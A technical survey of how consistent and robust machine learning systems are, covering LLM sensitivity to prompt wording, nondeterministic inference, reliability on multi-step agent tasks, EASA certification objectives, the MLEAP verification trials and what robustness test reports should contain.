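| Irrelevant details | The pilot adds that the coffee machine was broken |
| Spelling | "Runway" becomes "runwya" |
| Nothing | The model receives the same prompt five times |

The last test provides a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model's decisions can change even when the prompt is identical, so rewording may not cause every change that follows it. If 4% of decisions change between identical runs and 12% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 8 percentage points.

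### Average accuracy and consistency

The consistency rate is the share of questions for which a model gives the same answer to every variant of the question. Suppose two models each sort 100 reports, with five wordings of each report. Model A's only errors are on 10 reports, where it gives the same wrong answer to all five wordings. Model B gets just one wording wrong on each of 50 reports. Both models make 50 errors in 500 answers, but Model A's consistency rate is 100% and Model B's is 50%.

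| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency rate | 100% | 50% |
| Right under every wording | 90% | 50% |
| Right under at least one wording | 90% | 100% |
| Right by majority vote over the five wordings | 90% | 100% |

Engineers could look for what A's 10 reports have in common and keep similar reports away from the model. B's mistakes are harder to predict, but a vote over several wordings would remove them.

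The consistency rate also depends on the number of variants. If each wording of a report independently has a 95% chance of a right answer, the model gets every wording right 77% of the time with five wordings but only 36% with 20. Some testers instead report the share of pairs that agree, which would be 80% for model B.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on differently worded versions of questions of fact and mathematics. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but up to 47% of questions received conflicting results from the least consistent models. GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model they tested, answered 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly in their original wording and 89.7% on average across wordings. It got 15% of the problems right under some wordings and wrong under others.

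Some of these conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions asked the same thing. If 5% of paraphrases changed the question's meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

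### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Early studies found much larger effects. Sclar and colleagues, whom Faghih and colleagues cite, reported that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from crude scoring. A scoring program may compare the probabilities of the listed options without checking the model's written answer, or reject a correct answer that uses a synonym. The researchers gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 instruction templates. With the usual scoring on one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each answer had the correct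 meaning.

Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test. For 73% of the questions, the answers under the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it was 52%. They present this as evidence that templates matter little. That is reasonable for ranking models by average accuracy, but a safety engineer would worry about the other 27% of questions, where the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

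Multiple-choice scoring can mislead in other ways. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), crediting paraphrases of each answer option narrowed the gap between models' English and Spanish scores. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines how the multiple-choice format contributes to apparent errors in deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A clinician who read the free-text advice without seeing the reference answers agreed closely with how the model judges classified it (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). This supports using free text in such tests, although only one clinician took part.

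Better scoring does not remove the problem in medicine. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needs to see a clinician. Rewriting a case may change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' still fell substantially. This selection favours the physicians, because it excludes the cases that changed their majority's recommendation, but it makes a change in meaning a less likely explanation for the models' errors.

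In the pathology tests from *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), too, rewording had no detectable effect on the average accuracy of four systems that answer questions about tissue slides, but it changed 8–23% of their answers.

### Have newer models improved?

Newer models appear to be modestly less sensitive to wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. The tests included 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general research tasks, each with five runs and five paraphrases.

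The latest models generally handled paraphrases somewhat better, but the researchers' measure of robustness compares average accuracy with and without rewording, so it misses changes that cancel out. The researchers also measured how consistently a model succeeded or failed when it repeated a task. A task scored 1 if all five runs had the same outcome, 0.36 if four agreed and 0.04 if three agreed. These scores remained low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

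Model size seems to help more with sensitivity to wording. In a study of 50 open models, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were less sensitive to rewording. Extra training on example tasks and adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity. In Faghih and colleagues' tests of six sizes of Qwen 3, the larger models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

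Some current models still change many of their answers when difficult questions are reworded. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test with medical images, rewording changed 19.3% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 22.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. These figures come from the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most often, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

A highly consistent model can also be inaccurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the small models it tested on medical questions but the least accurate, with 33.0–43.5% of its answers correct. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a model trained only to answer paraphrases consistently learned to give every question the same answer, so the training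 had to reward accuracy as well.

### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and the text should be identical.

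The differences start with rounding, which also complicates formal verification. Rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. In a language model, the resulting differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced the variation to the way servers process requests from many users together in a batch. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Each core can calculate complete sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may divide one sum among several cores to keep them busy. Combining the parts changes the order of addition, so the rounding in one user's request depends on how many other requests the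 server is handling.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were always the same. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight. After Thinking Machines rewrote the model's operations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

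This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new software. Improving one component reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the ordinary software. The engineers had not put much effort into speed, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further.

Greater numerical precision also makes results more stable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, accuracy varied between combinations, especially for models that reason at length. It hardly varied with 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory.

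Consistency differs greatly between systems. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, a health-screening study, repeated 400 cases five times at temperature 0. A GPT model gave inconsistent answers in 15.5% of cases and a Gemini model in 1.0%, although their most frequent answers were about equally accurate. Raising the temperature to 0.1 made little difference. The two systems were configured differently, so the models alone may not explain the gap.

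The airline should test variants of each report even if identical prompts always give identical answers. If "inspect" and "no action" are almost tied for a report, changing a comma could still reverse the decision.

### Tasks with many steps

Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so an early difference between two outputs can affect everything that follows. The difference may be harmless, as when one output says "Queens" and the other says "New York City" and both are correct. In an emergency procedure, though, it could change which switches the model sets later.

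Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. The tasks covered two light aircraft and included restarting a failed engine and dealing with an electrical fire. The model read instruments and set switches while a pilot was assumed to fly the aircraft. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal without breaking a safety rule from the aircraft's handbook. Each model attempted each task three times, and the table shows five of them:

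| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% |

Models with almost the same average differed in how often they could repeat a success, but the gap is only six tasks for each similar pair and may partly be chance. Across all 12 models, 30.6% of model-task combinations included both a success and a failure. For ten of the models, more than half of the steps omitted in failed runs were ones the same model had carried out in another run of the same task, so it could evidently perform them, but not reliably.

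About two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the most critical goals but missed other required steps. The models also lacked the emergency checklist a pilot would have, so the results don't show how they would perform with one.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. That may not matter when an agent is gathering information, but it does when a fire must be out before anyone restores power.

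There is also some evidence that errors accumulate. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models played the controller in radio exchanges. Their performance recovered when the researchers replaced the models' earlier messages with the human controller's, and the researchers concluded that accumulated errors were a major cause of failure. Part of the gain may instead have come from seeing the controller's style, because the researchers scored the models on how closely their wording matched the controller's. Even the best configuration matched poorly, and the researchers recommend keeping current models out of the control loop.

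### Changes to a hosted model

Many developers use a language model that runs on its provider's computers. The provider may change the model's weights, the hidden instructions added to every prompt, or the software that groups requests. Running the same weights on different processors can also change the output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier work in which outputs at temperature 0 varied with the type of processor and how the server divided the model among processors.

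A review of AI in clinical chemistry, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, recommends that laboratories standardise and document their prompts and settings as part of the validated procedure. It treats a change of model version as another source of variability. Developers can ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, but the hardware and batch size may still vary. If they run an open model on their own computers, they control the updates, although Thinking Machines notes that ordinary server software still gives varying results.

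To detect changes, the airline could send the same 200 test reports every day. If 2% of the answers normally differ from the reference answers because of run-to-run variation, the airline should expect about four differences a day, with a standard deviation of about two. Sixteen differences would be a strong sign that something had changed. Unlike the drift monitors for the camera, this test keeps the inputs fixed, so snow or a new type of fault cannot cause the increase.

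### What formats, votes and checks can repair

A fixed output format can limit the model to the three permitted decisions so that other software can always read the answer, but it can't ensure that the decision is right. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), models got critical details such as runway identifiers wrong even when they correctly identified the type of instruction. A message that names runway 27L instead of 27R still has a valid format. Yuan and colleagues' simulated cockpit rejected commands that broke its format, but the models still omitted steps.

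As with retrained networks, voting helps only against mistakes that vary from run to run. In Faghih and colleagues' mathematics test, voting over different wordings raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from an average of 89.7% to 93.6%, which was no better than the 94.0% it achieved with the original wording alone.

A vote over five runs also takes five times as much computing as a single run. In a procedure with many steps, the system has to vote before each action, because a vote at the end cannot undo a switch change the model has already made.

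Making the model follow an explicit procedure may work better than letting it search for advice. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a medical triage system that carries out a written guideline. The system was run ten times on each of 50 scenarios, and in 47 of them it chose the right level of urgency in every run. A version that read the guideline as a whole did so in 43 scenarios, and a version that searched the web changed its answer between runs in 13. With only 50 scenarios, the difference between 47 and 43 could be due to chance. The two guideline versions were almost equally consistent, so most of the improvement in consistency over web search probably came from having the guideline.

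A second language model can check the first, but it is also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that no wording of the instructions was best on every dataset. Two models may also misread a report in the same way. The airline could check more independently by comparing the camera's recorded estimates with satellite positioning. It could then ground any aircraft whose camera had been wrong by more than 100 metres, regardless of the pilot's report or the model's output.

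## What do regulators and standards ask developers to show?

Regulators have to decide which test results are enough for approval. In European aviation, EASA's Concept Paper of March 2024 lists objectives for machine learning and, for many of them, the kind of evidence that would probably meet them. EASA can refer to the paper in an individual certification project, although it is not law and the agency doesn't regard it as definitive. One of its worked examples, a visual landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean, is a real system similar to the invented runway camera.

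### Six objectives for stability and robustness

EASA uses the prefix LM for learning management and IMP for implementation, the step that turns a trained model into one that can run on board.

| Objective | What the developer has to do | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Choose measures of stability and robustness, and set acceptable levels | Planning documents that explain the choices |
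| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | The effects of replaced examples, added noise, wrong labels, random starting weights and training settings |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across its whole operational design domain (ODD) | Tests with expected disturbances such as sensor noise, in ordinary and extreme conditions |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Tests with snow or fog, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs |
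| IMP-09 | Verify stability again on the version that will run on board | The same kinds of test as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Verify robustness again on that version | Tests with rare or extreme conditions and unfamiliar inputs |

LM-11 is about training stability and LM-12 about input stability, so evidence for one does not count towards the other.

EASA sets no numerical limits; the applicant proposes them under LM-02. EASA notes only that the limits generally depend on the use case and that the perturbations in stability tests should represent the ODD. For the runway camera, the developers could derive a limit from the flight path. On a three-degree descent, a distance error of 20 metres puts the aircraft about 1 metre too high or too low. If the safety assessment allows 1 metre for this source of error, 20 metres is a defensible limit. A limit of 60 metres would be much easier to meet, but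 the safety assessment would have to allow 3 metres.

The hardest part of LM-12 is covering the whole ODD. Suppose that ten conditions, such as the sun's height and the wetness of the runway, describe the camera's ODD, and that the developers divide each into four ranges. There are then 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations. For average performance, EASA asks developers to cover every pair of conditions. There are 720 pairs of ranges, and each test landing approach covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen approaches are enough, though they may never combine low sun, a wet runway and worn markings. For stability, EASA asks developers to cover the whole ODD and doesn't name a similar shortcut.

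EASA considers formal proofs promising for LM-13, but says they appear to be limited to local evaluations, such as checking inputs close to a single image.

EASA also suggests using optimisation programs to find adversarial inputs and then retraining the network with those inputs added. This can require a lot of data, because if developers retrain the network after testing reveals a shortcoming, the old test set may no longer count as independent and they may have to collect a new one.

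### Why EASA asks for some tests twice

Engineers often simplify a trained network to make it fit an aircraft computer. If they store every weight to the nearest hundredth, for example, a weight of 0.126 becomes 0.13. A network may have millions of weights, and these small errors can add up for some pictures. The on-board processor may also use different mathematical software. EASA therefore asks the applicant to state in advance how far the outputs of the original and on-board versions may differ, and to check that the conversion has preserved the properties verified earlier. The applicant also has to set a limit on how long the on-board version may take to compute an answer.

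EASA's list of evidence for LM-13 includes adversarial inputs, but its list for IMP-10 does not. A developer who follows the lists literally could therefore search for harmful perturbations before the conversion but not after it. The developer must separately show that the conversion preserved the network's properties, which may reveal a problem, but only if the developer listed resistance to such perturbations among those properties.

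Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained. If they use it unchanged, EASA lets them rely on the supplier's documentation for LM-11, provided it is sufficient. If they train it further for their own task, LM-11 applies to them in full. This can be a problem in practice, because they may be able to repeat the final training stage but not the supplier's original training.

### An objective that theory can't yet meet

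A further objective, LM-04, asks for a numerical limit on the gap between a model's errors during development and its errors in service. EASA gives an example of such a bound from statistical learning theory:

gap < √((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the chance that the bound fails, and *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. With 50,000 pictures, *δ* = 0.05 and a *d* of 10,000, the limit is 0.68, so a classifier with no training errors could still be wrong 68% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion pictures.

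This is the same difficulty as with Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability bound. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it points to bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large separate test set. The objective remains, but the practical way to meet it is to test the finished network statistically.

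### Which rules are in force?

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It drafted them in response to the European Union's AI Act and intends them to work in other areas of aviation later. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

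EASA is also revising the Concept Paper, and accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. The 2024 issue covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. The new draft adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The draft's other additions, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that follow explicit rules or logic), don't fit LM-11 well as EASA wrote it in 2024. A developer can replace one labelled picture in the camera's training set and retrain, but in reinforcement learning the controller's actions determine what data it collects, so one early change can alter all the data it collects afterwards. A hand-written planner has no training data to replace, so a measure of plan stability would be more informative than a retraining test.

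An industry standard, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, is meant to supply some of the detail. The two standards bodies were still writing it together when EASA issued its 2024 guidance. EASA doesn't mention the standard in the overview of its AI work for the September 2026 conference, so the overview gives no evidence that developers can already use the standard to show compliance.

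In the same overview, EASA argues that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. For a program that sorts pilots' reports, someone would have to read every report, not just the ones the program marked as urgent.

### How MLEAP tried the objectives on aviation systems

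EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year, EU-funded research project that tried out some of the objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. The report gives their views, not EASA's official position. Numalis sells Saimple, a verification program that the team used in several trials, so it had a commercial interest in showing that formal methods were useful.

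The team examined a network that finds damage in pictures of aircraft, two speech recognisers for air traffic control, and the neural networks that imitate the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu.

| System | Training stability (LM-11) | Input stability (LM-12) | Robustness (LM-13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage inspection | Tested for the final training stage only | Proved for very small changes, no useful result for larger ones | Performance fell sharply with blur, noise and brightness |
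| Speech recognition | Not feasible on the project's computer | First attempts at proofs on individual recordings | Errors rose with faster speech and were very frequent with some accents |
| ACAS Xu | Original training not available | Seven of ten requirements proved, three refuted | Not tested separately |

### Retraining was the main obstacle

The project's graphics processor did not have enough memory to train the larger speech recogniser, and a single training run on ordinary processors would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. The team tried a smaller version, with 95 million weights instead of 317 million, which took 10 hours to train. But its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) was about 1.0, compared with 0.35 for the original model. The retrained network made about as many errors as there were words, so its stability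 would not have been worth measuring.

According to EASA's report, an auditor checking an applicant's evidence for LM-11 might need access to the applicant's computers or equally expensive ones of their own. Smaller companies may not be able to afford the tests.

Training the damage-inspection network from scratch took four days, so 20 retrainings would take 80 days. The team instead repeated only the last stage, which uses 3,695 aircraft pictures and takes a few minutes. Precision for one class of dent stayed at about 55% even after they removed more than 60% of the pictures. For another class, it began at about 10% and rose considerably after they removed about 70%. The team reasonably warns against reading much into the second result, because the network was so poor at that class initially.

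Two smaller trials with public data allowed a closer look at individual examples. In one, a network was trained on about 1,000 pictures from a space mission to recognise craters. The team removed more and more pictures and trained again each time. Accuracy began at about 97%, fell sharply when about 10% of the pictures were missing, and recovered at 12%. Many of the pictures removed just before the fall showed craters from directly above, while those removed just before the recovery showed them at a slant. The team concluded that the network had learned two kinds of crater and that the removals had upset and then restored the balance between them.

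In the other trial, a network classified heartbeats, with up to 50,000 recordings in each of five classes. Removing one recording from each class raised or lowered test accuracy by around 10 percentage points. So few recordings seem unlikely to matter that much, and EASA's report describes no comparison in which the team changed only the random seed. The results of both trials therefore show that the training procedure was unstable, but not that the missing data caused the instability.

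### What the proofs could cover

To make proofs practical for the damage-inspection network, the team replaced one of the mathematical functions between its layers with a simpler one. The change raised the network's average precision, a score that accounts for both missed damage and false alarms, from 52% to 80% for one class of dent but lowered it from 67% to 15% for the other. The proofs therefore apply to a different network from the one in the robustness tests. An applicant who did the same would have to deploy the simplified network or find another way to verify the original.

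The team analysed 48 pictures in which the network had marked 105 areas, 61 of them correctly. They allowed each pixel in and around a marked area to change by one brightness level, up or down, which gives even a grey patch of 50 by 50 pixels 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Every classification stayed the same, including the wrong ones. For larger changes, the bounds were too loose to show whether the network was unstable.

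The crater network gives a clearer picture of how the choice of perturbation affects a proof. The team first let every pixel change at once, and used two ways of calculating bounds:

| Permitted change in every pixel | Pictures proved stable with looser bounds | Pictures proved stable with tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 brightness level | 1,129 of 1,312 | 1,212 of 1,312 |
| 2 brightness levels | 72 of 1,312 | 157 of 1,312 |

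Even with the tighter bounds, doubling the permitted change reduced the share of pictures proved robust from 92% to 12%. At two levels of permitted change, the tighter bounds proved more than twice as many pictures robust as the looser ones, so at least some of the failures to prove robustness were due to the method, not the network.

The team then modelled two disturbances that the camera would meet in space. Radiation can leave a bright straight line across a picture, and stray light can produce a pale ring. When only the pixels on such a line could change, but to any brightness from black to white, the team proved 50% of the pictures stable. For the ring, it proved 84% stable under a change of one level and 33% under a change of ten levels. Describing the real disturbance precisely let the team prove stability under changes far too large for such proofs when every pixel could vary.

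This approach works for disturbances with a simple shape. Engineers could describe a scratch or a speck of dirt on the runway camera's lens this way, but not fog, whose effect covers the whole picture and varies with distance.

EASA's report presents what its writers believe to be the first use of formal methods on a speech recognition system. They allowed a small disturbance across a whole recording and checked that the words "thank you" remained in the transcript. The words remained at every disturbance level tested, but the computer could not handle levels high enough to find where they would change. The method also maps which parts of a recording influence each word. When the network misheard "I" as "and", it had used a larger part of the recording than expected. The team says these maps are not yet ready for interpretation, so they are a research result that an applicant could not submit.

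Failed proofs can also help find labelling errors. In the heartbeat trial, several recordings with unstable classifications were mislabelled in the data set. A doctor or engineer with time to recheck only a few hundred labels could therefore start with the least stable cases. However, stable cases can be mislabelled too, especially if the same mistake occurs many times.

### ACAS Xu and the limits of checking requirements

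The program nnenum proved seven of ten standard requirements for the ACAS Xu networks and found counterexamples to the other three, including 35 for one requirement. It did not map the whole region in which a network breaks a requirement. With such a map, designers could make a backup system take over in that region.

EASA's report nevertheless treats LM-12 as almost automatically satisfied, because the networks compute functions made of straight pieces. That argument is weak, because a straight line such as *y* = 1,000*x* magnifies every input change a thousandfold. The report also says separate robustness tests are unnecessary, because a proof for the whole ODD includes its extremes. This would be right if all the proofs had succeeded, but three of the ten requirements failed.

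Even a full set of proofs would not replace an analysis of the closed loop, as Bak and Tran's work on complete encounters showed.

### Adverse conditions

For LM-13, the team used statistical tests instead of proofs, applying increasing amounts of blur, motion blur, noise and brightness to 522 test pictures from the damage-inspection system. For one class of dent, performance collapsed under nearly every disturbance. The other class did a little better, and under ordinary blur its score levelled off at about 30%. The team suspects that the training pictures were unbalanced or that one kind of dent is harder to learn. It suggests adding altered pictures to the training set.

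Two speech recognisers were tested on 3,595 recordings played at increasing speed. Both performed fairly well until the recordings were about 25% shorter than normal, and then one got worse faster than the other. Ranking them only at normal or slightly higher speed would have missed this difference, so developers should test a disturbance at several strengths instead of choosing one in advance.

One recogniser had average word error rates between 0.88 and 0.91 on recordings with German, Swiss-German and Swiss-French accents before the team added any disturbance, against a target of 0.10. Speeding up these recordings could hardly make the transcripts worse, so an error rate that stayed flat would be little evidence of robustness.

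### What the MLEAP team recommends

In *MLEAP*, their summary of the project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues recommend different methods for different objectives. They consider statistical tests the only suitable method for training stability, because a training algorithm is too large to verify formally. For the input stability of a finished model, they recommend both statistical tests and proofs. For robustness, they prefer statistical tests and would add expert-designed scenarios for particular dangers that an automatic search might never produce.

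The full report for EASA also explains how developers should use the results. For each disturbance in the ODD, they should raise its strength step by step until performance begins to fall, and report where that happens. If a model easily confuses two classes, they should examine how far typical inputs are from the boundary between them, then change the training data or settings to move the classes apart. They should also check which parts of an input influence the answer, in case a stable network relies on a misleading pattern, like the ink marks in the skin-cancer example.

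Galibert and colleagues conclude from the trials that EASA's requirements are applicable. The evidence is reasonable for LM-12 and LM-13, at least for small networks and well-defined disturbances. It is much weaker for LM-11, because the team could not carry out a full retraining test on any of the three aviation systems. They acknowledge how demanding this test is, but do not propose a less demanding one for a network that takes weeks to train.

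### Standards outside aviation

International standards use different vocabulary from EASA. Galibert and colleagues explain that EASA connects stability with regular inputs and robustness with adverse ones, while the ISO/IEC standards on AI tend to put both under robustness. A robustness report written for an ISO/IEC standard could therefore include a test of ordinary sensor noise, which EASA would count as evidence for LM-12 but not for LM-13. Developers can avoid confusion by listing the exact disturbances beside each result.

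The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys the methods, Part 2 covers formal methods, and the draft of Part 3 covers statistical ones. Numalis edits documents in this series, which may partly explain why MLEAP divides the methods in a similar way. The Part 3 draft lets whoever writes the test choose the size of the perturbations.

Other standards start from the safety of the complete machine. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI techniques for which existing functional safety standards are enough, those for which additional methods could fill the gaps, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A small decision tree may therefore need a different safety argument from a large neural network, even for the same task. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components that produce inadequate outputs although nothing has broken,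 such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to many sectors, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings, and the Act mentions backup systems as one solution. Developers must also address deliberate attacks, such as manipulated training data and adversarial inputs.

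The Act has no direct counterpart to LM-11. Article 15 covers tampering with the training data, but doesn't explicitly require developers to check whether an innocent change, such as a cancelled data-gathering flight, would have produced a different system. It also doesn't specify how large a disturbance a system must withstand. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy, so a buyer can at least compare that figure with the needs of the task.

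Aviation is a special case because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA says the Act has to fit with existing aviation safety rules and certification procedures, and it proposes a way to do this in NPA 2025-07. A developer of the runway camera would therefore look mainly to EASA's rules for detailed requirements, while the maker of a high-risk system for a power grid would work from the Act itself.

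The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

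## What must a report of these tests contain?

EASA lets developers propose their own measures and limits, so an assessor has to work out from the test report what it means for a network to be "94% stable". The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as a record from development together with a statement about it that someone can verify. A percentage alone doesn't meet this definition, because the assessor can't tell whether it came from a thousand proofs or from twenty favourable images.

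### The perturbations and the test points

A report should give the exact perturbations and explain why their size matches the operating conditions. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, tested an Airbus prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people from a taxiing aircraft. They found it much more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness. But their noise test let each pixel change independently up to a limit, while their brightness test changed every pixel by the same amount. The noise test at 0.1 therefore includes every brightness change of up to 0.1, so at equal sizes the network had to be at least as sensitive to noise as to brightness. A reader can see this only because the paper defines both perturbations. To know which matters more in service, the reader would also need measurements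 of how much noise and brightness variation the camera meets.

A report should give separate results for each size of change. The verification program in *FocusBranch* (2026) checks changes to a few pixels, and it verified 87.8% of 3,189 candidate problems as robust. The share was 99.8% when three pixels could change and 86.6% when five could, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many problems of each size the researchers included. They tested the two networks with the loosest bounds only at three pixels, so the true drop in the share from three pixels to five may be steeper.

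The choice of test points can also mislead. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes tests of a network trained to decide whether a picture contains a runway. The researchers shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, left out those in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels, and drew test points only from pictures that the network had classified correctly. These choices are reasonable for comparing verification methods, but a reader unaware of them might take the results as evidence about a landing aircraft, even though the runway grows through all the omitted sizes as the aircraft approaches.

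A report should explain how the developers chose the points, because some researchers choose points that are difficult. In one test set from the 2026 verification competition, 18 of the 60 problems were ones that the program α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, according to Ladner and colleagues. The designers took a fixed number of problems from each level of difficulty, so those 18 don't show how often the program fails on ordinary pictures. The report should also list how many points fall in each part of the ODD, including the parts with none.

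### Rates, extremes and seeds

Every rate needs a confidence interval and the number of independent trials it is based on. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. In the classification papers, the best method typically beat the next by one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images, so the difference was five images. They estimate that a convincing one-point improvement would need at least eight times as many test images.

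Since an average can hide the worst case, a report should also give the largest change found and the conditions in which it occurred. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, calculate an aircraft's position from the corners and markings of the runway in a picture, and note that the calculation becomes sensitive to small errors at low altitude. A report on a landing camera should therefore give results by height as well as by distance.

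For training stability, the report should give the number of seeds and explain how the developers picked the network they present. If the share of provably stable pictures varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of ten networks will typically be about 8 points above the average by luck alone. The report should also define any "±" it uses. Under conference guidelines reproduced in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), authors should specify what kind of variation their error bars capture and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. If 25 networks have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the standard error of their average is 2 metres, and a reader who mistakes this for the standard deviation will think the networks agree five times as closely as they do.

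### How hard did the search look?

If a worst-case search finds nothing, the reader needs to know how strong the search was. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 search programs on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best results of all the programs combined. One method, a self-adjusting form of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts. A report should therefore give the method, the library and its version, the number of steps and restarts, and the quantity the search was set to increase.

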